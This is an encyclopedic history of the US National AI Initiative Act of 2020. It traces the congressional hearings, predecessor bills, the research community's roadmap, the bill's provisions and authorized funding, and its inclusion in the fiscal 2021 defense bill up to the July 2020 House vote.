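# The drafting and enactment of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020

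## Congress and AI research before the bill, 2018 to early 2020

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 set up a coordinated United States federal programme of civilian research, standards and education in artificial intelligence (AI). Representatives Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced it in March 2020 as H.R. 6216. It never got a separate vote, but the House added it to the annual defense bill that July. It became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Donald Trump's veto of the defense bill.

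By March 2020, most of the ideas in H.R. 6216 had appeared in hearings, a White House order, two earlier bills or a long report by computer scientists.

### How Congress makes a law of this kind

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. If the committee's leaders want the bill to move, they schedule a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far and lapse when the two-year Congress ends, so their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next one.

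H.R. 6216 was an authorization bill. It would create programmes and set how much Congress may spend on them, but the money would have to come from an appropriation, a separate law that often provides less. The dollar figures in the AI bills are all authorizations, so they are a better guide to what the sponsors wanted than to later spending.

The House and Senate must also pass identical text. When their versions differ, negotiators from both chambers can write a single version, called the conference report, which each chamber then votes on without changes. The President signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto if two thirds of those voting in each chamber agree.

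The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, goes through the same steps, but by 2020 Congress had passed one every year for nearly six decades. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Research Policy Blog* calls it "must pass" legislation. Time for debate and votes is scarce, especially in the Senate, and a modest bill with little opposition can still fail because Congress doesn't get to it. So members try to attach such bills to the defense bill. Congress had already handled AI policy this way once. *Snapshot*, a mid-2019 overview of federal AI policy by the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke, describes how rival proposals for a national commission on AI ended in a compromise inside the defense bill for fiscal year 2019. That commission dealt with national security, whereas a programme of university grants and technical standards has a much looser connection to defense.

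### The House Science Committee and the quantum law

Such a programme fell naturally to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee), which oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes research grants to universities; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that also helps industry write voluntary standards; and the research arm of the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest computers. Lucas named these three as the agencies that would lead federal work on AI in his written statement for a June 2019 hearing, included in the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

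Johnson was the committee's senior Democrat in 2018 and became its chairwoman in 2019, after Democrats won the House. Lucas then became ranking member, the minority party's senior member. The two therefore controlled what the committee could do with bipartisan support.

The committee had recently shown that it could get a research programme through Congress as a standalone bill. On 26 June 2018 its Republican chairman, Lamar Smith, introduced the National Quantum Initiative Act with Johnson's support and scheduled the markup for the next day. The House passed the bill on 13 September, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 13 December. Trump signed it on 21 December, less than six months after its introduction.

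The quantum law authorized about $1.2 billion. It coordinates the work of several agencies, mainly NIST, NSF and the Energy Department, through a National Quantum Coordination Office. NSF and the Energy Department have set up new research centres under the law. H.R. 6216 has much the same structure, with a coordinating office in the White House, roles for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department, and a set of research institutes.

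The quantum law may have been a model for H.R. 6216. The firm Lewis-Burke wrote that the AI legislation of the day had either "been modeled on" recent quantum research policy or dealt mostly with ethics. It wrote this more than half a year before H.R. 6216 existed and did not say which bills it meant, but the description fits two bills from the spring of 2019. If the quantum law shaped H.R. 6216, it probably did so partly through those two bills.

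### Hearings and a White House order

Smith announced the quantum markup on 26 June 2018, at a hearing on AI called by two of the committee's subcommittees. The hearing was mainly about artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. The transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists three witnesses: Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress; Greg Brockman, co-founder of the AI company OpenAI; and Fei-Fei Li, who chaired the education charity AI4ALL. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, fell ill and sent written testimony.

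The members' opening statements covered much of the later agenda. Smith said that China was by some accounts investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI in 2016 was $600 million. He also said that the committee would mark up a bill directing NIST to continue its work on AI. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, wanted Congress to settle what the federal government's role should be, and he raised jobs, retraining and the danger that biased data would produce biased results. Citing a report that Persons had led, he listed gaps in research on regulation, data quality, employment and ways to build ethics into software.

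On 11 February 2019, before the next full hearing, Trump signed an executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which created the American AI Initiative. According to Lewis-Burke, the order encouraged agencies to work together and to fund research, put an existing committee of federal officials in charge, and assigned NIST to plan the government's part in technical standards. On 21 June the administration updated its strategic plan for AI research. Seven of the plan's eight strategies dated from the Obama administration's 2016 version, including shared public datasets, standards and attention to ethics. The eighth, partnership with companies, was new.

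An executive order can set priorities for agencies, but it cannot authorize new money, and a later president can revoke it. Johnson pressed the point about money when the full committee met on 26 June 2019, saying that leadership requires a willingness to invest. She also complained that the order and the plan treated ethics "as an add-on"; she wanted it included in every stage of research, design and deployment. H.R. 6216 reflects that complaint in a clause, absent from the earlier bills, that would require applicants for NSF and Energy Department grants to submit an ethics statement.

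Three of the four witnesses that day came from outside government: Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI. The fourth, Georgia Tourassi, used AI to study cancer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary by an association of social science societies, the discussion covered bias, health care and the changing nature of work, and speakers said several times that more social science was needed. In his opening statement, Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, said the committee would work "over the next few months" toward bipartisan legislation to support a national AI strategy.

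The committee held another hearing in September 2019, on AI and the workforce. Witnesses from government, industry and universities urged Congress to prioritize ethics, bias and the growing contact between people and robots, according to Nextgov's *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions* (2019). The article described the hearing as part of the work on a national strategy. Baird had spoken of a "few months", but the bill took almost nine.

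### The institutes that needed no statute

NSF began work on large AI research centres before Congress legislated for them. Lewis-Burke reported that by mid-2019 the agency had brought together officials, companies and private foundations to discuss the idea. Later that year NSF announced the National AI Research Institutes programme, which offered each institute up to $20 million over five years. The first competition produced seven institutes, which began work in 2020.

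No law required NSF to set up its AI research institutes programme. NSF can start or end such a programme under its general powers. H.R. 6216, introduced in March 2020, included a part entitled "National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes", which would have written the existing programme into law and let other agencies fund institutes too.

### Two bills from the spring of 2019

Lipinski turned his 2018 questions into a bill, the Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act, or GrAITR Act (H.R. 2202), which he and Tom Reed, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 April 2019. The *GrAITR Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) would have had the President establish a "National Artificial Intelligence Initiative", the same name that H.R. 6216 uses. It also provided for a coordination office, a committee of federal agencies, an advisory committee of experts, and separate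 parts for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department.

Six weeks later, on 21 May 2019, Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, S. 1558. It was the first bill from the Senate's new AI caucus, and Defense Daily's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks To Invest $2.2 Billion In AI* presented it as an effort to match China.

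Heinrich also tried the defense bill. He drafted a floor amendment to add the whole proposal to the defense bill for fiscal year 2020, as a new title at the end of its first division. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, authorizes sums that come to exactly $2.2 billion over five years, so it seems to carry the money of S. 1558 unchanged. The two proposals compare as follows, in authorized sums per year for fiscal years 2020 to 2024:

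| | GrAITR Act | Heinrich's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | $90 million | $40 million |
| NSF research centres | up to 5, at $10 million each | up to 5, at $20 million each |
| Energy Department | $225 million | $300 million |
| Five-year total, with all five NSF centres | $1.825 billion | $2.2 billion |

Apart from the money, long stretches of the two texts are identical. Both begin by stating that several federal committees were doing overlapping work on AI. In a section about the agencies' own committee, Lipinski's version gives the job of writing the strategic plan to the outside advisers. This looks like a slip, and Heinrich's version corrects it. Heinrich's version also adds requirements that industry hold no more than half the seats on the advisory committee, that one NSF centre be at a college that serves minority students, and that at least one Energy Department grant go to one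 of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, two of which are in New Mexico.

None of these proposals passed. The defense bill for fiscal year 2020 became law without Heinrich's title. LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, a bill-tracking page, shows no action on S. 1558 after it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB2202* (2019) also shows no action on the GrAITR Act after it was referred to the House Science Committee.

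Parts of Lipinski's GrAITR Act nevertheless survived in H.R. 6216, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), as introduced. The duties it gives the White House office closely follow those in the GrAITR Act, down to the phrase "point of contact on Federal artificial intelligence activities". H.R. 6216 was either drafted from the GrAITR Act or shares an earlier source with it. Lipinski was an original cosponsor of H.R. 6216. Other details changed from bill to bill. The advisory committee, for instance, belonged to the White House science office in Lipinski's bill, to NSF in Heinrich's and to the Secretary of Energy in H.R. 6216.

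### The computer scientists' roadmap

On 6 August 2019, after the spring bills and before H.R. 6216, the research community published a long request. It resulted from three workshops on what AI research would need over the next two decades, sponsored by the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The consortium is an arm of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and industrial laboratories. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, then the society's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University, its president-elect, led the work.

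*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) describes an imbalance between companies and universities. Companies had built up the datasets, computers and large engineering staffs that modern AI research depends on, and they kept most of these to themselves. Universities, which do more of the long-term work, still relied largely on short grants to individual professors, many of whom were leaving for industry. Speech recognition had needed four decades of mostly academic research before it was ready for the market. Gil and Selman warn that without similarly sustained research and better equipment, the basic questions would go unanswered and industry's progress would suffer too.

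Its main request was for a national AI infrastructure. This would include open collections of data, software and testbeds (controlled settings in which researchers can try out AI systems), research competitions run by the scientists themselves, and national research centres, each shared among many universities to work on a broad theme such as trustworthy AI. Each centre would cost about $100 million a year for at least ten years and support roughly 100 professors, 200 AI engineers and 500 students. "Mission-driven" laboratories, at a similar annual cost, would work inside hospitals, schools and homes. Gil and Selman also asked for training at every level and programmes to keep researchers with doctorates in academia, and they insisted that none of the money should come from existing research grants.

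In a summer 2020 post, *Update on AI Bills in Congress*, the Computing Research Association (CRA) said that H.R. 6216 "was heavily influenced and informed by" this work. CRA had an obvious interest in the claim, since its own consortium had organized the roadmap. Its first public comment was milder. The day after the bill was introduced, CRA thanked the committee for consulting industry, academia and government, "including input from community-led research roadmapping efforts" (Computing Research Association, 2020).

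Although research centres are the most visible similarity between H.R. 6216 and the roadmap, they are the weakest evidence that the bill drew on it. The bill provides for institutes that span several institutions and work either on one sector, such as health or education, or on a cross-cutting problem such as trustworthiness. These resemble a combination of the roadmap's laboratories and centres. But both bills from the spring of 2019 included multidisciplinary centres before the roadmap came out, and NSF was planning its own. The institutes' renewable five-year terms are also closer to those bills than to the roadmap, in which Gil and Selman wanted at least ten years. NSF's institutes get at most $4 million a year, a twenty-fifth of what the roadmap proposed for a centre.

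The bill matches the roadmap more closely on data and testbeds. One of the bill's findings is that researchers have limited access to good datasets, computing resources and realistic places to test their systems, and the roadmap describes almost the same problems. The bill would have NIST produce curated datasets and would let institutes run testbeds, whereas the GrAITR Act went little further than promoting data sharing. The administration's strategic plan of June 2019 is another possible source, because it also called for shared datasets and test environments.

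The best evidence of the roadmap's influence is in two smaller provisions of H.R. 6216. One would require NSF to let grant applicants budget for software engineers, whom the roadmap called for in large numbers. The other would allow education grants to pay for efforts to keep AI researchers at universities. Neither idea appears in the GrAITR Act or in Heinrich's amendment. On these points, CRA's claim that the roadmap "heavily influenced" the bill seems fair. But Lipinski's bill already included the coordinating office, the committees and the division of work among three agencies four months before the roadmap came out.

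## The bill as introduced in March 2020

Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216 on 12 March 2020 with four other members of the House Science Committee. Lipinski, a sponsor of the GrAITR Act, and Jerry McNerney of California were Democrats, and Pete Olson and Randy Weber of Texas were Republicans, so each party supplied three of the six sponsors. The House referred the bill to the Science Committee, whose leaders had written it.

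In the joint announcement from the House Science Committee (2020), Johnson said the country had to act now to "cement our global leadership" and make sure that AI systems were trustworthy. She wanted faster investment in research, education and training, "all governed by principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness, and transparency". Lucas, who differed mainly in emphasis, called AI a critical tool for growth and economic competitiveness and mentioned the wide range of issues it raises. He warned that the United States would lose its "narrow global advantage" without a broad national strategy.

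The bill serves both aims, largely through the word "trustworthy". It would require the President to set up the Initiative, a programme with four purposes: to keep the American lead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to maximize the benefits for all Americans, and to prepare the workforce. The second purpose makes Johnson's concern something the country could compete on. The sponsors' priorities are easier to tell apart elsewhere in the bill. The strategic plan and joint budget address Lucas's call for a strategy, while the ethics statements and research on bias address Johnson's concern.

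### Findings and definitions

The bill runs to 56 pages in the version printed by the U.S. House of Representatives. It opens with nine findings, which are not binding but describe the problems that the later parts address. According to the findings, the government lacks a clear understanding of what AI can do and how it might affect the economy, national security and jobs, and there are no adequate standards for evaluating AI systems before and after deployment. The findings also describe federal funding as "largely insufficient" for large interdisciplinary projects, and the field as failing to keep its researchers and less diverse than the American population. None of them mentions China, although Smith had opened the 2018 hearing by discussing Chinese spending.

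The bill defines AI as "a machine-based system" that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this definition, the system perceives its environment through inputs from machines and people, turns those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action.

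Nearly all of this wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The first part of the definition appears almost word for word in a recommendation on AI that the OECD's council adopted in May 2019. The three steps appear in a longer description in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, from the same year.

The House drafters made three changes to the OECD's wording. They replaced "and/or" with "and" in two phrases from the longer OECD description, "machine and/or human-based inputs" and "real and/or virtual environments". They left out models that people build by hand, which that description also covers. They also omitted a sentence, found in both OECD texts, about AI systems operating with varying levels of autonomy.

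Read literally, the bill's definition is therefore narrower. It would arguably exclude an expert system with rules handwritten by specialists, as well as a program that takes no input from people. The drafters may simply have wanted to avoid "and/or", which is poor form in a statute. The difference mattered little in this bill because it would fund research and guidance, not regulate AI systems.

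"Trustworthy" matters more to the bill, but it isn't among the nine terms the bill defines. The bill would instead require NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability, safety, privacy, robustness and fairness. This let the sponsors agree on the goal without first agreeing on what fairness in an AI system means.

### The White House office and the committees

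The first of the bill's five titles sets out how the Initiative would be run. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would create the Initiative Office, appoint its head and staff it partly with people on loan from other agencies. The office would serve as the public point of contact, organize outreach, and encourage agencies and companies to adopt the Initiative's results early. The bill authorizes no money for the office but gives the OSTP director 90 days to send Congress an estimate of its costs and each agency's share.

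The Interagency Committee would bring together 18 named agencies, including NIST, NSF, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The White House science director would chair it with an official from NIST, NSF or the Energy Department, and those three agencies would rotate the second chair each year. The committee would have to write a strategic plan within two years of enactment and update it at least every three years. The plan would set goals and ways to measure progress. It would also explain how agencies would choose the research that needed federal leadership, fund long-term work across disciplines, provide data and computing, and support research on ethical, legal, environmental and safety questions. The agencies would work with the President's Council of Economic Advisers to track how much AI contributed to economic growth.

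Each year the committee would also propose a joint AI budget to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget request. The committee would give Congress a single account of what each agency in the Initiative was spending on AI, covering both civilian and military work. The bill lets the committee propose a budget but gives it no power to move money from one agency to another.

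The bill gave seats on this committee to the Defense Department, its research agency DARPA, and the Director of National Intelligence. It was otherwise designed for civilian agencies. It defined "agency head" as the head of any executive agency "other than the Department of Defense", so the department could not have used the bill to fund a research institute.

The bill places the Advisory Committee under the Secretary of Energy, who would appoint its members in consultation with the White House science director. This is slightly odd, because the committee would advise the President and the Initiative Office, and the text gives no reason for it. Members would come from universities, companies, nonprofit and civil society groups, and federal laboratories. The bill does not set the number of members or industry's share of the seats, which Heinrich's amendment had limited to half. It also exempts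 the committee from the rule that federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

The Advisory Committee would review, among other things, American competitiveness, the balance of spending across the Initiative, and whether the Initiative dealt adequately with ethical, legal and safety issues. It would also follow the state of the science, "including progress towards artificial general intelligence". The bill uses that phrase only once, does not define it, and sets no special deadline or budget for the task. Still, the provision would have given an official body a standing duty to tell the President and Congress how close researchers were to such systems, which were the main subject of the committee's June 2018 hearing. The first report was due within a year of enactment, early enough to influence the strategic plan, and later reports were due at least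 every three years.

Title I also orders two studies. NSF would have 90 days to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine how AI affects the workforce. Their report would be due within two years and would cover the jobs AI creates and changes, along with the data researchers still lack. The Government Accountability Office would have one year to survey the civilian computing resources the government supports at universities and federal laboratories. It would also estimate what public and private users will need for AI over the next five years and recommend how to meet that need.

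### Research institutes and the risk management framework

Title II would open NSF's institutes programme to every civilian agency, and NSF would link the institutes in an "Artificial Intelligence Leadership Network". ASME's *Bipartisan National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 Introduce in the House* (2020) compared the institutes to Manufacturing USA, an existing set of institutes, led by NIST, that bring companies and universities together.

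Each institute would need both public and private partners. An institute that worked on a particular sector, such as farming or health, would also have to include work on the ethical, social, safety and security implications of AI in that sector. Applicants would have to describe what outside partners would contribute, including private data and computing. Agencies could accept donations from companies to support an institute but could not give the donors special consideration in return.

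Title III covers the work of NIST, which would support research on measurement and help develop voluntary standards in areas such as privacy, auditing, and a system's ability to withstand unexpected inputs and deliberate attacks. Within two years, NIST would have to "work to develop" a risk management framework with other agencies and outside organizations. It would then update the framework periodically.

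The framework would provide methods for judging how trustworthy an AI system is and reducing its risks, steps for putting those methods into practice, and case studies from particular sectors. It would have to fit existing voluntary standards, including international ones, as closely as possible, and could not require any specific solution, product or service. A company could therefore ignore the framework without breaking the law, but Title V would require the Energy Department to review its policies for managing risk in AI projects and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with the framework.

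The bill set a shorter deadline, one year, for NIST's guidance on voluntary data sharing. For datasets about people, the guidance would include standards for describing how the data was collected and which populations it left out. Such descriptions would help a user notice, for instance, that a set of medical images came almost entirely from one group of patients. Witnesses and members had raised the problem of biased data at the committee's hearings in 2018 and 2019, and these standards were one of the bill's more practical responses.

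### Research grants and the ethics statement

Under Title IV, NSF would fund AI research on a very wide range of subjects, including computer vision, robotics, human-AI cooperation, and botany and zoology as sources of ideas about learning "beyond the human cognitive model". It would also fund research on ways to explain algorithms and reduce bias, the social effects of AI on historically marginalized groups, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do. NSF would also pay for teaching at every level from school to adult retraining. Universities that received money for graduate traineeships would have to offer courses or training in technology ethics and require their trainees to take part.

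Title V gives the Energy Department a programme closer to its mission. The department would apply AI to large simulations and scientific datasets, develop specialized computing hardware, and open its supercomputers to AI work, upgrading them where necessary. It could award grants to companies as well as universities and national laboratories. It would also study explainability, bias and safety, which the bill describes in much the same words it uses for NSF's research.

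Both agencies would have 18 months to change their instructions to applicants so that every proposal covered by the rule included an ethics statement before the agency made an award. The bill suggests three kinds of content, "as appropriate":

- the potential benefits of the research to society
- any "foreseeable or quantifiable" risks, including products or other results that could cause significant harm to society, intentionally or not
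- technical or social ways to reduce those risks and, where suitable, a plan for using them

For example, a researcher who wanted to improve face recognition in poor light might have listed searches for missing people as a benefit and covert surveillance as a risk, then proposed limiting access to the finished software. The agency would have to issue clear guidance on which risks counted and align the rule, as far as practical, with existing requirements for research on human subjects. It would encourage grant holders to update their statements in their annual reports.

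NSF's director would have to consider the statement during review, along with any relevant comments from the scientists who assessed the proposal. The statement would then "factor into award decisions as deemed necessary by the Director". The Secretary of Energy would have the same discretion. Either official could reject a proposal over a serious risk that the applicant had ignored, or give the statement almost no weight. The bill has no pass mark, no separate ethics panel and no penalty for failing to carry out a mitigation plan.

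Supporters disagreed about how many researchers the rule would cover. The House Science Committee's one-page summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), describes an obligation for "all research proposals" at NSF, which would include those from chemists and archaeologists with no interest in AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had funded AI safety research, understood the rule more narrowly. In his letter to the sponsors, *Support for H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), he welcomed ethics statements from researchers seeking money for AI research.

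The text supports either reading, though the committee's broad one seems somewhat stronger. NSF's rule is in a subsection on AI research grants, which favours Tegmark's reading. But the rule applies to "any proposal for funding", whereas the paragraph just before it, on software engineers, covers only proposals "under this section". The rule's preamble also refers to "a number of emerging areas of research, including artificial intelligence". On the committee's reading, the AI bill would have changed the application process for most of American academic science.

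### The money

The bill authorizes separate sums for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department in each of five fiscal years. In millions of dollars, they are:

| Fiscal year | NIST | NSF | Energy Department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.00 | 868.00 | 200.00 | 1,132.00 |
| 2022 | 70.40 | 911.40 | 214.00 | 1,195.80 |
| 2023 | 77.44 | 956.97 | 228.98 | 1,263.39 |
| 2024 | 85.18 | 1,004.82 | 245.00 | 1,335.00 |
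| 2025 | 93.70 | 1,055.06 | 262.16 | 1,410.92 |
| Five years | 390.72 | 4,796.25 | 1,150.14 | 6,337.11 |

NIST's authorization grows by about 10% a year, the Energy Department's by 7% and NSF's by 5%. NSF still accounts for about three quarters of the five-year total of $6.34 billion.

That total is nearly three times the $2.2 billion in Heinrich's amendment, and NSF accounts for all of the increase. The shares for NIST and the Energy Department each fall between the sums in the two 2019 proposals. NSF's share rises from at most $500 million over five years to almost $4.8 billion. The earlier proposals authorized money only for NSF's research centres, whereas H.R. 6216 covers its AI grants and education programmes generally.

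A higher total, "nearly $6.5 billion", has circulated more widely. It appears in McLaughlin's *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* (2020), an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and the center's *AI Legislation in 2020* (2020) repeats it. McLaughlin's own figures for the three agencies, $391 million, $4.8 billion and $1.2 billion, add up to about $6.4 billion. Part of the excess comes from rounding the Energy Department's $1.15 billion up to $1.2 billion, and the rest has no obvious source.

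Whichever total is used, the bill only set limits on what Congress could later appropriate and did not itself provide money. Much of the first year's money would probably have paid for work the three agencies were already doing. McLaughlin put the government's planned spending on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020 at $1 billion, close to the $1.13 billion the bill authorized for the following year.

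The bill authorizes no sum for the Advisory Committee, the two studies or the institutes programme. The institutes programme is in Title II, and NSF's money is for its activities under Title IV.

### Endorsements and first assessments

The House Science Committee's web page *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists 15 organizations that endorsed the bill. The page carries the date of the bill's introduction, but some of the endorsement letters came later. The list is good evidence of who supported the bill, but because the sponsors' own committee compiled it, it provides no evidence about who opposed it.

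Companies and their trade associations liked the risk management framework most. IBM (2020) listed it first, ahead of workforce training and access to government supercomputers. BSA (2020), which represents software companies, expected it to strengthen public trust in AI, and the business software company Workday was "particularly pleased" with it. Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, praised the sponsors' leadership but did not single out a provision. None of the four mentioned the ethics statement. Companies had good reason to prefer the framework, which would give them voluntary government guidance on managing risk.

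Researchers stressed research and education. The Computing Research Association singled out the institutes, the workforce provisions and the "strong focus on ethics, safety, security, and equal opportunity". Carnegie Mellon University's *Statement on House Science and Technology Committee Introduction* (2020) called the bill a blueprint for keeping the American lead and praised its attention to education and ethics. A social science institute at Penn State (2020) pointed to the many opportunities for research on the social and behavioural side of AI.

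Tegmark's letter for the Future of Life Institute, dated 24 March, went into the most detail. He praised the ethics statements and the safety research that the bill assigned to all three agencies. He also supported NIST's framework. He said it would help researchers think about the ethics of their work even when no grant required them to, and would help federal agencies follow draft White House guidance on regulating AI, which relied on risk assessment methods that NIST would now have to develop.

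Some supporters were mainly interested in one part of the bill. The Partnership for Transportation Innovation and Opportunity, a group concerned with how self-driving vehicles will affect workers, endorsed only the section on the workforce study. The Energy Sciences Coalition's *Statement in Support of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2020), a letter dated 5 August, gave particular support to the Energy Department programme. The coalition is an alliance of 100 organizations that exists to promote that department's research.

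In March, McLaughlin called the bill the most ambitious attempt yet by Congress to advance AI. For comparison, he cited estimates that the Chinese government had spent between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion on non-defense AI research in 2018. He argued that more money would let NSF fund all the projects it considered highly competitive, which it had struggled to do. He also expected NIST's work to give developers useful guidelines and to inform later regulation.

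His reservations were about what the bill left out, mainly ways to bring people into government and teaching. He wanted scholarships, modelled on an existing cybersecurity programme, for AI students who agreed to work for the government afterwards. He also proposed part-time teaching fellowships for government and private-sector workers, and awards for professors who promised to stay in academia for five years.

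The bill's eligibility rules for student funding seem to be a further weakness. McLaughlin noted that most students in AI-related graduate programmes in the United States came from abroad, and he welcomed the traineeship grants because universities could use them to pay students' tuition. But the bill allows those payments only for citizens, nationals and permanent residents. It limits NSF's AI fellowships in the same way, so most students in these programmes could have received neither.

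## From standalone bill to part of the defense bill, March to December 2020

H.R. 6216 made no progress as a standalone bill. The U.S. House record lists only its introduction and its referral to the House Science Committee, both on 12 March 2020. Eleven more members signed on, for a total of 11 Democrats and 6 Republicans, but the committee held no markup and published no report, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

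This is a little surprising, since Johnson set the committee's schedule and Lucas supported the bill. The COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted committee work that spring, probably explains part of it. By the end of June, the sponsors also had a faster way to pass the bill, as part of the defense bill.

Because the bill skipped markup, the Act has no committee report. A committee normally publishes one when it sends a bill to the full House, explaining each section and including a cost estimate and the views of members who disagree. Agencies and courts often consult the report when the text is unclear. The committee's one-page summary is the closest thing to an official explanation of, for instance, how many NSF applicants the ethics rule would cover. Any opponents of the rule also had no committee vote at which to object on the record.

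### Horn's amendment

Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who had cosponsored H.R. 6216, sat on both the House Science Committee and the House Armed Services Committee, which writes the defense bill. Two other cosponsors, Rick Larsen and Seth Moulton, also sat on Armed Services, according to the membership list in the committee's report on the defense bill, *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020). At the committee's markup on 1 July 2020, Horn offered the AI bill as a new part of the defense bill, Division E.

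The markup papers of the House Armed Services Committee list Horn's amendment as log item 394. It was one of 53 items in an en bloc amendment, a package that members adopt in a single vote. The cover sheet describes its 67 pages in one line: "Establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative." Other items were requests for a briefing on ammunition that travels through water and for a list of foreign recruitment programmes that threaten national security. Two others contained recommendations from the national security commission on AI that Congress had created in an earlier defense bill, so the package already dealt with AI, though mostly as a military matter.

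The drafters seem to have converted the bill quickly. The file is time-stamped 29 June, two days before the markup. They renumbered the sections to fit the defense bill, so that section 101 became section 5101, but missed a few cross-references. The definition of an institute still refers to "section 201(b)(1)", and another clause refers to a report under "Section 106 of this Act".

Most of the wording was identical to H.R. 6216, but some changes were substantial. The new text no longer excluded the Defense Department from the definition of "agency head", so the department could fund a research institute. It also dropped, without explanation, all of the bill's funding authorizations. A defense bill was perhaps an awkward place to authorize billions for NSF.

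Some additions reflected the pandemic. Horn's version directed the President to build the AI capabilities needed to respond to emergencies "such as pandemics" and added similar language to the strategic plan and to NSF's list of research subjects. None of this language is in the final law.

Other additions dealt with universities and standards. NSF would give universities grants to recruit AI professors, covering their salaries for up to three years. McLaughlin had complained in March that the bill did too little to keep professors in academia. NSF would also offer fellowships to social scientists, lawyers and ethicists to work on technology ethics. NIST would develop standards for documenting how developers had trained and tested a model. H.R. 6216 had limited NIST's guidance on describing datasets to data about people. The guidance would now apply to any data used to train an AI system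 and would cover where the data came from and what uses its owners had authorized.

Horn's text also included a new "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It said the government should use the Initiative to gain the benefits of trustworthy AI while preventing systems that cause harm. The examples of harmful systems were high-risk systems that attackers can easily fool, high-risk systems that damage people's privacy or security, and "artificial general intelligence systems that may become self-aware or uncontrollable". H.R. 6216 had called only for advice on progress toward artificial general intelligence and had not described it as dangerous.

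### The research resource task force

The longest new section came from Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat and a cosponsor of H.R. 6216. On 4 June she had introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, H.R. 7096, with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, among its cosponsors. The bill went to the House Science Committee and never received its own House vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 7096* (2020), a page on a bill-tracking site. Horn's amendment included the bill's task force less than four weeks after Eshoo introduced it.

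The "research resource" would give researchers and students across the country access to computing power, teaching tools, technical support and public datasets prepared for use in AI. It would address the imbalance between companies and universities that Gil and Selman had described in their roadmap. Horn's amendment and the final law both set up a task force to investigate whether the country should have such a resource and to plan how it would work, but neither creates the resource.

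The task force would have 12 members: four from federal agencies, four from universities and four from private organizations. The directors of NSF and the White House science office, or their designees, would lead it. Its plan had to name an agency to run the resource, propose a way to pay for it, and deal with security, privacy and access to government data. An interim report was due within a year of the members' appointment and a final report six months after that. The task force would disband within 90 days of the final report.

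Senators Portman and Heinrich, who had introduced S. 1558 in 2019, sponsored a similar proposal in the Senate, the National Cloud Computing Task Force Act (S. 3890). According to the Center for Data Innovation, the bill called for experts from universities, government and industry to draw up a detailed plan for a national cloud computing system for AI research.

### The vote in the House

The House took up the defense bill, H.R. 6395, on 20 July. Under the resolution governing the debate, the House replaced the Armed Services Committee's text with a new version from the Rules Committee and treated that version as already read. Near the beginning, the text in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) refers to "four divisions" but lists five, the last of which is the National AI Initiative Act, evidently because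 somebody added Division E without changing the number.

Besides the AI Act, the bill contained another civilian science measure, which set up a federal programme on sustainable chemistry with its own coordinating body and strategic plan. The excerpts in the National Academies' *Public Law 116-283* show that this programme also became law.

During the debate the House adopted an amendment from Conor Lamb, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Mike Garcia, a California Republican. The amendment required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, to set up a centre for AI at its environmental data archive. The House passed the defense bill on 21 July by 295 votes to 125.

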